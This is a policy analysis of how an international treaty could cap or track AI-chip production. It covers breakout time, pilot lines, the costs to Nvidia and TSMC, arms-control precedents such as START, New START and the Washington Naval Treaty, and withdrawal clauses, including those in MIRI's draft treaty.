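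The equivalent for chips is a pilot line, a small production line where engineers develop a new manufacturing process. It would add few accelerators while the cap lasted, but it could make the expansion afterwards much more productive. Suppose a state expands to 12,000 wafer starts a month when its cap ends. It would need 11.6 months to make a million accelerators at 15 per wafer, but 9.3 months if a pilot line had raised the yield to 25 per wafer.

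This would probably help China more than Taiwan, because SMIC is still on an older process and has more room to improve. Chip design matters too. A state that could not design new accelerators under the cap could still make old ones, but it would need, for example, about 2.5 times as many H100s as B300s for the same computing power.

A treaty could copy Iran's rule by making pilot lines destroy their wafers after testing, with inspectors watching. It should also count the lines' capacity towards the cap. If the state with the 4,000-wafer fab also had a pilot line that could start 1,000 wafers a month, using both would shorten its breakout time from 16 months to 14.

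These rules would slow work on other chips, since phone chips and AI accelerators use some of the same processes and engineers need to run many wafers to find rare defects. Companies would also have to let foreign inspectors see some of their most valuable secrets. And the rules wouldn't stop engineers from improving yields on ordinary production lines, much as Iran could have made its existing centrifuges spin faster. To account for these improvements, the parties could cap the number of working accelerators or their computing power, in addition to the number of wafers.

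### Preparing for the end date

A new fab takes years to build, and a chipmaker can do most of the work before it starts its first commercial wafer. TSMC broke ground on its first fab in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024. Customers have often waited a year or more for the most advanced lithography machines. In 2023 TSMC warned of delays in Arizona, which it blamed on a shortage of skilled workers.

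If a cap covers only wafer starts, a state could do all of this while the cap is in force. Suppose a new fab takes 36 months: 18 for the building's shell, six for the clean room (the filtered space where the machines stand) and 12 to install and test the machines, called tools. Tools arrive 12 months after they are ordered. The state already starts 4,000 wafers a month for accelerators, has no access to finished accelerators, and wants the new fab to start another 8,000 wafers a month. The new fab's first accelerators come out six months after it starts its first wafer.

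The rules in the table are cumulative, so each row adds a ban to those above it.

| Banned until expiry | Share of the 36 months a state could use up before expiry | First wafer in the new fab | Time from expiry to 1,000,000 accelerators | Time from expiry to 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts above the cap | 36 months | At expiry | 7.3 months | 37 months |
| Installing tools | 24 months | 12 months later | 10 months | 45 months |
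| Ordering tools | 12 months | 24 months later | 10 months | 53 months |
| Building shells and clean rooms | None | 36 months later | 10 months | 61 months |

With a threshold of 1 million, rules stricter than a ban on installing extra tools would add no warning, because the existing fab would reach the threshold in ten months, before the new one had produced anything. With a threshold of 10 million, each further ban would add about eight months of warning.

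Finke notes that if developers prepare because they expect no renewal, the limits might have to cover preparation too, which would make them harder to enforce. The end date could also attract lobbying over renewal. A company that had spent billions on an empty fab would have a strong reason to lobby against renewal, so preparation could make the cap's expiry both more likely and more dangerous.

Tool orders are probably the easiest kind of preparation to control, because only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under the Iran deal, a Procurement Channel had to approve many of Iran's purchases of nuclear equipment. It was due to close after year 10, just as Iran could begin to expand its nuclear program. The Institute for Science and International Security suggested keeping it open for another ten years. A chip agreement could likewise keep tool purchases under review after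 the cap ended.

A ban on ordering tools would hurt toolmakers, as well as chipmakers that wanted the same machines for other products. It would also delay any large expansion until two years after the cap's official end, so a government that had bargained hard for that date would see the ban as an extension of the cap. The ban would do little to stop a state that could make its own tools.

A ban on building shells and clean rooms would be easy to check by satellite, but it would also catch fabs that make chips for phones and cars, since the buildings look much the same. Spare tools would need a numerical limit. Iran's plan said only that centrifuge production should be "consistent" with the plan's needs, and the Institute for Science and International Security feared that Iran would read this as permission to make hundreds or thousands of extra machines. Chipmakers also keep spares for ordinary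 reasons, so inspectors could not assume that a large stock meant a state was preparing to expand production.

A state could also build data centres before the cap ended, so that it could use new accelerators as soon as they arrived. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, although Finke cites a frontier data centre that took only around four months. Limits on spare power and cooling would prevent this head start, but would also restrict data centres that companies build for ordinary cloud services.

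## Whether governments and chipmakers would accept permanent limits

The rules that would keep a cap effective, such as tightening it every year or banning extra tool orders, would all make the cap more expensive. If the cap were permanent, chipmakers and their customers, who are now expanding faster than ever, would bear that expense indefinitely.

### What a cap at current output would cost

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. The figure includes networking equipment as well as AI accelerators. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of it, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, so opposition to a cap would extend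 beyond the largest technology companies.

Nvidia expects revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter, even without selling any data-centre processors to China. An extra week in the quarter accounts for about $9 billion of the rise, so growth may be slowing. But its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. Its products cost it about $29 billion in the last quarter, so at that rate the commitments would cover more than three years of production. Unless the contracts run for that long, Nvidia has promised to buy far more than it could use under a cap at current output.

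TSMC is making similar bets. In July it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion (快科技, *台积电看好AI发展趋势 未来三年资本支出显著高于往期*, 2026). It plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026). Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded, so he could not tell whether the shortage would grow or shrink. Analysts expect the company to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027 (张, *台积电法说会*). Wei also told analysts that TSMC did not intend to leave business to anyone else.

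AI companies have made long commitments too. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, although the money pays for buildings and power as well as chips, and such plans can change.

At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales come to about $430 billion a year. The table shows what the company would forgo if a cap held sales at that level. The growth rates are illustrative.

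| Yearly growth without a cap | Sales forgone in the first year | Sales forgone over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $108 billion | $760 billion |
| 50% | $215 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| 100% | $430 billion | $4.7 trillion |

The growth rate in the last row is close to Nvidia's recent rate, but three more years of doubling would take its yearly sales to $3.4 trillion, which is hard to believe. The middle row is the best guide to what a cap on the number of accelerators would cost Nvidia, because the number sold has been growing by roughly 40 to 60 percent a year and Nvidia could still charge more for better chips under such a cap. The cost to the whole industry would be higher, since the table leaves out Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

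Chipmakers might lose much less than the table suggests, because they could raise prices. If customers wanted 50 percent more accelerators than the cap allowed, Nvidia could charge more until demand fell to the permitted number. Buyers would bear most of the cost, along with toolmakers such as ASML, which would have fewer new fabs to equip. A cap that gave each company a quota based on its past sales would also protect established companies from new competitors. If governments auctioned the quotas instead, they would collect much of the gain from higher prices, and chipmakers would have far less reason to agree.

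A cap at current output would also add little warning time. A state that controlled all of the world's production could reach the illustrative threshold of a million accelerators in about a month. To extend that to ten months, negotiators would have to cut production by 90 percent. A cut of that size would cost Nvidia about $390 billion a year at today's prices, before counting any growth. Companies would therefore most easily accept the caps that do the least for other states' security.

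### Domestic production as a national goal

Both the United States and China are paying companies to build more fabs. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a 25 percent tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. The US government also took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel that year. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment, perhaps enough for four more fabs, according to TechNews' *台積電加碼美國投資 1,000 億美元！估有望再增建 4 座晶圓廠* (2026).

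China set up the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Its leaders have promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies during the 2026–2030 plan. American export controls have made these breakthroughs more urgent, because Chinese companies cannot count on buying foreign chips or the best foreign tools.

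The American goal is easier to reconcile with a cap than China's. The United States mainly wants to depend less on Taiwan, and it could do so under a fixed world total if production moved from Taiwan to Arizona. Taiwan would lose from this move, and many Taiwanese see their chip industry as a reason for other countries to defend them. China wants its own production to grow in absolute terms, so it could accept a limit on the world total only if its share were allowed to rise substantially.

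### Why Iran refused permanent limits on a small industry

Iran's enrichment had almost no commercial value. The 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed it to run produced about 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which would have been worth about $500,000 at an illustrative price of $100 per SWU. In 2014 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the country needed 190,000 SWU a year. At the same price, that would have been worth $19 million, less than Nvidia's data-centre business takes in every half hour.

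Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's only nuclear power plant, so Iran did not need to enrich uranium to keep it running. Iran still accepted years of sanctions that cost it far more than enrichment could have earned, and it would limit its capacity only for a fixed period. Even after the strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026, it offered to halt enrichment for only a few years. It was defending what it saw as a right, along with its national pride and perhaps the option of building a bomb.

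This could mean that a permanent chip cap would be harder to negotiate, because the United States and China have similar concerns about status and security and also have a huge market at stake. It could also mean that commercial interests are easier to satisfy than national pride, because a government can compensate companies for lost sales. Scher and colleagues mention the US government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays for it, though they discuss using it to gather existing chips into monitored sites.

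Compensation might work for a short cap, but under a permanent one its cost would grow every year that demand grew. In the middle row of the table, the cost would start at $215 billion and pass $1 trillion by the third year. The pessimistic conclusion is more convincing for a cap that holds output well below demand.

### Why "practical needs" would not limit chip production

The 2015 deal expected Iran's enrichment to match its "practical needs". This standard was vague, but other governments could at least have compared Iran's centrifuges with its reactors. Perkovich and colleagues said Iran's programme had not met the standard before the deal, and thought Iran would raise fears of a bomb if it built far more capacity than it needed once the limits lapsed.

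Even a plant that met the standard could have been dangerous. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU of enrichment a year, and the uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000. A plant that Iran built only to fuel one reactor could therefore have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in under three weeks.

The same problem is worse for chips, because nobody can say how much computing power a country needs. A reactor burns a known amount of fuel, but AI companies have so far found a use for every accelerator they could buy. If a treaty let a state make as many accelerators as its companies had ordered, orders from TSMC's customers could justify every plant TSMC is planning.

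Negotiators could instead define need as the number of chips required to replace old ones. The largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. If companies replaced each one after about four years, they would need roughly 430,000 a month, about half of what the world was then making. They would need fewer still if the aim were to replace only the computing power, since new chips are faster. Inspectors could at least calculate a limit based on replacement, but it would also freeze the existing distribution of computing power, most of which is in the United States.

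### Could equal treatment make a permanent cap acceptable?

Iran could complain that the deal singled it out. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil also enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, and no treaty limits their capacity in the same way. A chip agreement could apply one rule to every party, so the United States would accept the same inspections and type of limit as China.

The same rule would still affect the United States and China very differently. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is between 1 and 2.3 percent of American companies' output. If both countries permanently froze production, China would be agreeing to stay that far behind. If each country could make the equivalent of a million Nvidia B300s a year, American companies would have to cut production by about 85 percent, while Huawei could multiply its output by 6 to 16.

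Earlier arms-control treaties offer precedents for both equal and unequal limits. The START treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each, which was practical because their arsenals were comparable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited large warships in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan came to resent its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A permanent freeze on chip production would put China in a much weaker position than Japan was in under the naval treaty.

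A compromise could hold American output flat while China's rose to an agreed level. This would make the cap more acceptable to China, but the United States would give up one of its main advantages. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A US government would probably agree to that only if it feared advanced AI more than it feared losing to China.

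### A cap on AI accelerators alone

A narrower cap would not affect most products. Phones still provide 21 percent of TSMC's revenue, and AI chips use only a small share of advanced logic production. Scher and colleagues expect little effect on other industries because inspectors could recognise AI chips by their specialised circuits and large amount of high-bandwidth memory. They concede that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so designers would have a reason to make products that fell just outside the definition.

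Some companies might even support a narrow cap. TechNews reports that Wei said rising component prices were hurting consumer electronics. If a cap reduced orders for AI memory, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could make more ordinary memory for phones and computers, which would probably lower its price.

For TSMC, though, the exempt products are the less valuable part of the business. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and some other processors, brought in 68 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The new plants TSMC is building are also mostly for these chips. The company forecasts 44 percent sales growth for 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), and without AI it would probably grow much more slowly. An exemption for phones would win over phone makers but do little to change chipmakers' position.

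### MIRI's Article VI

In Article VI of their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) try to control chipmaking without stopping it. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the fab until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. If they could not monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

By default, the article would let the parties sell AI chips to one another, but a sale of equipment for making AI chips would need the unanimous approval of the treaty's Executive Council. The Council would first consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The rule for equipment is stricter because fabs outlast chips. The parties would normally refuse to sell either to outsiders, so access to chips would be a reward for joining.

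This would cost chipmakers much less than a fixed cap, because output could keep growing as long as inspectors could track it. The council could still cap annual production, but its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could block a cap.

The equipment rule would be harder to accept than it looks because it covers sales within a country as well as between countries. Read literally, it would let China block a Californian toolmaker from selling a machine to an AI-chip fab in Arizona, and let the United States stop SMIC from buying Chinese machines. The United States would be giving up a large advantage, since today it restricts China's purchases of foreign tools without giving China any say over American fabs. China would gain a veto but would have to let the United States decide how fast China's chip industry could grow.

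Neither government seems likely to give the other such a veto permanently. A workable version might exempt replacement machines and apply only to the most advanced tools. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as equipment for AI chips, because the draft leaves sales of other advanced chipmaking equipment unrestricted among parties, and the same lithography machine can print both phone and AI processors.

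If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved impossible, the fallback would be a ban on making any new AI chips. A ban would leave fewer chips to smuggle, but the world would lose the benefits of using those chips for permitted purposes. Inspectors would also still have to check that fabs had closed or were making only other products.

A ban would put all of Nvidia's data-centre sales, worth $430 billion a year, at risk. As existing chips wore out or became obsolete, there would be less computing power for permitted uses, and pressure to end the ban would grow. As a fallback, the ban would take effect just after monitoring had failed, when the parties trusted each other least. They might find it easier to abandon the agreement than to impose its most expensive measure.

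### The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement

Governments have accepted international limits on their chip industries before, but only for a few years at a time. In the 1980s Japanese companies were driving American ones out of the market for memory chips, and the American companies accused them of selling below cost. In September 1986 the two governments signed the five-year US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement. The US government suspended its cases over unfair pricing and set minimum prices for each Japanese company, while Japan agreed to monitor the prices of its exports to other countries. In a confidential letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would hold 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

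The 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement set minimum prices, not limits on output, but Japan's trade ministry pressed companies to make fewer memory chips in 1987 to keep prices up. The shortage that followed in 1988 hurt American computer makers, while Japanese chipmakers earned large profits. This is the best evidence that established chipmakers can benefit from limits on supply. South Korea was not a party to the agreement, and the high prices helped its chipmaker Samsung become a leading memory maker. A lasting cap on AI chips would likewise reward any state that stayed outside it and could get chipmaking tools.

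Enforcement began early, in April 1987, when the United States put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, saying Japan had not kept its promises on prices and market access. The following year a trade panel upheld a European complaint that Japan's monitoring of prices on exports to other countries broke international trade rules.

The two governments replaced the agreement with another five-year one in 1991. They dropped the minimum prices and wrote the 20 percent expectation into the text. The foreign share reached 20 percent at the end of 1992. By the time the second agreement expired in July 1996, American companies had recovered their lead in world chip sales. Japan refused another market-share target, and a looser arrangement followed, built around regular meetings between the industry and the two governments.

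The agreement lasted almost ten years, but the parties changed its main terms halfway through and let it lapse when its original purpose had mostly gone. The United States did not get permanent terms even from an ally that relied on it for defence, though it may not have wanted them, because the problem was commercial and the market was changing quickly. An agreement to prevent an AI disaster would give governments a stronger reason to keep it in force, but the market for AI chips is changing at least as fast.

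### The US–China truce of October 2025

The most recent US–China bargain involving chips was even shorter, at about a year. In October 2025 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce in their trade dispute. China suspended export controls on rare earths that it had widened that month, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the suspension as part of a broader deal. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

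The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027 in September. Bessent wanted to find out whether the two sides could reach "a bigger deal", but didn't promise to finish one by January. He said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

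China announced its side of the extension on 9 November, one day before the deadline, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China's extension covered extra tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American organisations, while the United States kept its affiliates rule and its measures against Chinese shipping on hold. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen ten days later. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Ng (2026) also describes AI chips and export controls as unresolved in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said new American restrictions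 on AI chips could strain the truce further.

The truce limits how the two governments put pressure on each other but doesn't restrict chip production. Each side suspended its measures without repealing them, so it could quickly bring them back. This arrangement suits governments that don't trust each other, and the extension shows that a short deal can last beyond its first deadline.

The same arrangement would work badly for a capacity cap. A fab can take three years to build, and no chipmaker would cancel one because of a limit that might end in two months. If governments renewed a cap for a few months at a time, companies would keep preparing for its end, and unused capacity would grow with each renewal. To discourage new fabs, a cap would have to last much longer than a fab takes to build, perhaps five to ten years.

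### Which limits could be permanent

A limit is more likely to last if it costs little when demand grows and if both governments have their own reasons to keep it. The table gives a judgement on five options. The costs cover only Nvidia and use its current prices.

| Limit | Main cost | What governments would have to believe | Could it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking every new AI accelerator | Inspections and exposure of some trade secrets | Knowing a rival's supply of chips is worth being inspected | Yes |
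| Joint approval of sales of the most advanced tools | Slower expansion of fabs | A rival's future fabs are as dangerous as its present chips | Possibly |
| Ceiling at twice current output | None at first, but demand would reach it in under two years at 50 percent growth | AI may soon become much more dangerous | Only with regular revision |
| Cap at current output | $215 billion in the first year at 50 percent growth | Losing control of AI is a serious danger, and fewer chips would reduce it | Unlikely, but renewable terms are possible |
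| Cut of 90 percent, or a ban | $390–430 billion a year | Advanced AI would probably be disastrous whoever built it | Only while both governments believed this |

Tracking is the strongest candidate for a permanent measure because it would not reduce sales, and most states already accept nuclear inspections with no end date. Export controls on chipmaking tools also have no fixed end date, which shows that governments can accept open-ended limits on equipment. But those controls mainly restrict other countries' industries. Joint approval would be harder to keep because it would restrict the industries of the states that agreed to it.

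Whether a government would accept a cap on chip production depends partly on what it believes about AI. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of economic and military power will want to limit its rival's chips and make more of its own. It may support export controls, or a cap that locks in its own lead, but its rival would refuse such a cap. If a government thinks that any advanced AI might escape human control, it will see its own chips as part of the danger and have a reason to limit them, as long as its rival does the same.

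Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. A rough calculation supports them if a cap would reduce the danger. If Nvidia's sales would otherwise grow 50 percent a year, it would lose an average of about $590 billion in sales a year over the first three years, or about 0.5 percent of the world's yearly output of roughly $120 trillion. If a disaster would destroy one year's output, the cap would pay for itself by lowering the chance of disaster by half a percentage point a year. A much smaller reduction would justify the cap if the disaster were extinction. Lost sales are only a rough measure of the cost, because customers could spend the money elsewhere but would lose whatever the chips could have done.

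The government would also have to believe that limiting new chips would lower the risk by that much. Companies already own millions of accelerators and their algorithms keep improving, so someone could be very worried about AI and still doubt that a cap at current output would help. A lower cap would be more likely to work, but the government would need a much stronger belief to justify it.

Fear of AI alone may not be enough to make governments and chipmakers accept permanent limits. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 percent, yet Anthropic continues to build advanced AI. They explain this as a collective action problem, since a company that stops alone does not stop the others. Governments face the same problem, because each would have to be worried itself and also believe that the other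 was worried enough to keep the agreement.

There is little sign yet that governments or chipmakers would accept permanent limits. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could help the two countries understand each other's fears, but it does not require either to make fewer chips.

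If both governments became worried enough to accept a deep cut, they would probably still want a way to lift it once they considered advanced AI safe. Scher and colleagues also intend their restrictions to last only as long as the danger does, though they think that might be decades.

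## Ways to write the ending of an agreement

Governments that agreed to cap chipmaking would have to decide in advance how the cap could end. The main choice is whether it ends by default. A sunset clause makes the cap expire unless the governments extend it, while a treaty of unlimited duration keeps it in place until a party acts to end it. Arms-control treaties have used both arrangements, and some have combined them.

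| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party gave notice | 2 years | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, then as the parties decided | 3 months | The parties made it permanent in 1995 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | Ended in 2002 when the United States left |
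| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | 6 months | Ended in 2019 when the United States left |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | 6 months | Lapsed in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with one extension of up to five | 3 months | Lapsed in February 2026 |

Finke surveyed eight comparable agreements, including most of these, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

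### Fixed terms that governments can renew

START I limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Its text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, required the two governments to meet at least a year before its 15-year term ended and let them renew it for five years at a time. They let it lapse in December 2009, while they were still negotiating a replacement. New START did not take effect until February 2011, so for 14 months neither government had a treaty right to inspect the other's forces. Both said they would keep to the spirit of the old treaty, and no crisis followed. A gap that long would be more dangerous in a chip agreement, because the state in the worked example, with 12,000 wafer starts a month, needs only 9.3 months to make a million accelerators.

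New START could be extended only once, according to the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists 3 February 2021 as the date the two countries agreed to the extension, two days before the deadline. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump had offered a shorter extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. President Biden agreed to the full five years two weeks after taking office. If an agreement to limit chipmaking were extended this late, chipmakers would not know until the last week whether they could expand, so they would have good reason to prepare for expiry.

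In February 2023 Russia announced that it was "suspending" New START. It stopped sending data, notifications and information from missile tests, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw with three months' notice, but it had no clause allowing a party to suspend it. Russia ended most of the verification without giving notice or leaving the treaty. The US government still judged that Russia had made no large breach of the limits, but it could not tell whether Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

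A suspension like this would harm a chip agreement more, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not which chips a working fab is making. The earlier example allowed two months for inspectors to confirm a breach and ten months for the whole response. If confirming a breach took six months without inspectors, the whole response would take 14. The highest safe output would then fall by half, from 250,000 accelerators a month to 1,000,000 ÷ (14 − 6) = 125,000. An agreement could reduce this risk by treating any halt to inspections as a breach, so that other governments could respond without waiting for evidence about output.

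New START could not be extended again. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Such an informal promise can postpone an expansion, but either side can drop it without notice.

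New START also guarded against breakout by allowing each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 in total, so that neither could keep a large reserve of launchers ready to deploy. But it did not limit stored warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, while adding warheads to submarines would take many months and refilling 50 empty missile silos several years. Both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals. The fastest way to expand was therefore to use the stored weapons, which the treaty did not count. In a chip agreement, the equivalent would be finished accelerators.

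### A minimum term, then notice

The Washington Naval Treaty continued unless a party ended it. It took effect on 17 August 1923, when the parties deposited their ratifications, according to SDSU's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Under Article XXIII, in the copy on ibiblio, no party could end the treaty before 31 December 1936. A party that wanted to end it then or later had to give at least two years' notice, so the other governments could count on that much warning.

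Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, a step that Time said "all the world had long expected". The United States pointed out in a statement that the limits would stay in force until the end of 1936, so governments had two years to consider what came next. The treaty required a conference within a year of any notice. Japan walked out of the talks in January 1936, and Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty without it.

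For a chip cap, two years' notice would be more than twice the ten-month response time. It would also give the other parties long enough to order tools and open a fab of their own, if they already had an empty building with a clean room. A minimum term followed by long notice is therefore the best of the older models for preserving warning time. Chipmakers would also know that any cap would last at least two more years, so an empty fab would be a poor investment until somebody gave notice.

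The Washington treaty ended for every party once one of them gave notice. This rule would make no difference in an agreement between the United States and China alone. In a larger agreement, it would mean that the remaining parties didn't have to stay under a cap while a rival expanded, but a single departure would also free all of them to break out.

A minimum term can also outlast a government that wants to leave. The Paris climate agreement bars withdrawal for its first three years and then requires a year's notice. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but it could not leave until November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The United States rejoined under President Biden within months.

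### Treaties with no end date

The NPT began with a fixed term and became permanent. After 25 years, its parties had to hold a conference and decide by majority whether it would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. They could not choose to let it lapse. Some states without nuclear weapons wanted shorter extensions, to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. In 1995 the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote, and accompanied the extension with promises on disarmament and regular reviews.

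The NPT's approach is an attractive model for a chip cap because governments could see whether inspections worked before committing permanently. The NPT's majority rule prevented a few unwilling states from blocking an extension, but if the only parties that mattered to a chip cap were the United States and China, each would have a veto.

The ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, and the INF Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, were permanent from the start. Each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as START I or New START. These are too few treaties to prove that permanent ones last longer, and neither was permanent in practice. Both allowed a party to leave if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty because President George W. Bush wanted defences against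 terrorists and hostile smaller states, and it left the INF Treaty over Russian violations. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the INF limits either, according to If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

Governments could try to make leaving harder by omitting the withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would then let a state leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it, and the state would have to give at least 12 months' notice. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

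Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* traces this vague test to a dispute among the convention's drafters. One drafter, Humphrey Waldock, proposed listing which treaties without an exit clause states could leave, including most commercial treaties, and which they could not, including disarmament treaties. The drafters could not agree on the lists, so they referred to the "nature of the treaty" instead. A cap on chipmaking could reasonably count as either kind, so a government that wanted to leave would call it a commercial treaty and its rival would call it a disarmament treaty.

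Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke's example, an outside state that suddenly gets a chance to overtake the signatories, might not count as unforeseen if negotiators had discussed it. Better algorithms might not either, because people already expect them. If governments want either of these events to justify leaving, they should write it into the treaty.

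### When a notice period adds warning

If a departing state obeys the cap until the day it leaves, the other governments get

warning time = notice period + breakout time.

The next table uses the state from the worked example. That state has a cap of 4,000 wafer starts a month, makes phone chips until it breaks out, and then needs six months to produce its first accelerators.

| What the state does after giving notice | Warning with 4 months' notice | Warning with 12 months' notice |
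|---|---|---|
| Obeys the cap and adds no capacity | 20 months | 28 months |
| Obeys the cap, but has tools ready to start 12,000 wafers when it leaves | 13.3 months | 21.3 months |
| Starts 12,000 wafers a month for accelerators on the day it gives notice | 9.3 months | 9.3 months |

In the last case, the notice period adds no warning time, and the warning is shorter than the ten-month response time, though the other governments would at least have a clear breach to respond to.

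A state can give notice and stop complying at the same time. In February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the INF Treaty and immediately suspended its obligations. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a missile that the treaty had banned. States also commonly prepare to exceed limits while the limits still apply. Japanese designers began work in 1934 on the battleship *Yamato*, which was far bigger than the Washington treaty allowed, and builders laid the keel ten months after the limits ended.

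North Korea found another way to shorten a notice period. It announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the announcement one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it said it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still do not accept that it left properly. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice at any time before it takes effect, so a chip agreement should specify that a state that suspends or revokes its notice must serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

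Even full compliance may not preserve breakout time if the fabs already make accelerators. At 4,000 wafer starts a month, a state would lawfully finish 1.2 million accelerators during a 12-month notice period. If it kept them on its territory, it would pass the threshold before it left the agreement, and other states would have no warning beyond the notice period. To prevent this, the agreement could require a departing state to send its new accelerators abroad until the notice period ended.

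### MIRI's rule for departing states

Scher and colleagues deal with this problem more drastically in Article XV of their draft treaty, which is meant to run without an end date. A state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and spend those months making itself unable to build dangerous AI. Supervised by the treaty's technical body and council members, it must remove its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or "render them permanently inoperable".

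A state that did this would have a very long breakout time, because it would have no stock and no production. In the earlier example, a new fab takes 36 months to build and another six to produce its first accelerators. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no earlier treaty that requires as much of a departing member.

It is hard to see why a large state would comply, since a government that leaves to build more powerful AI would be destroying the hardware it needs. The United States has more than 10 million H100-equivalents, which would cost over $300 billion to replace at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for an H100. The loss could be even larger, because the rule may also cover many chips that aren't used for AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, defines advanced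 chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the processors in phones and many chips in cars.

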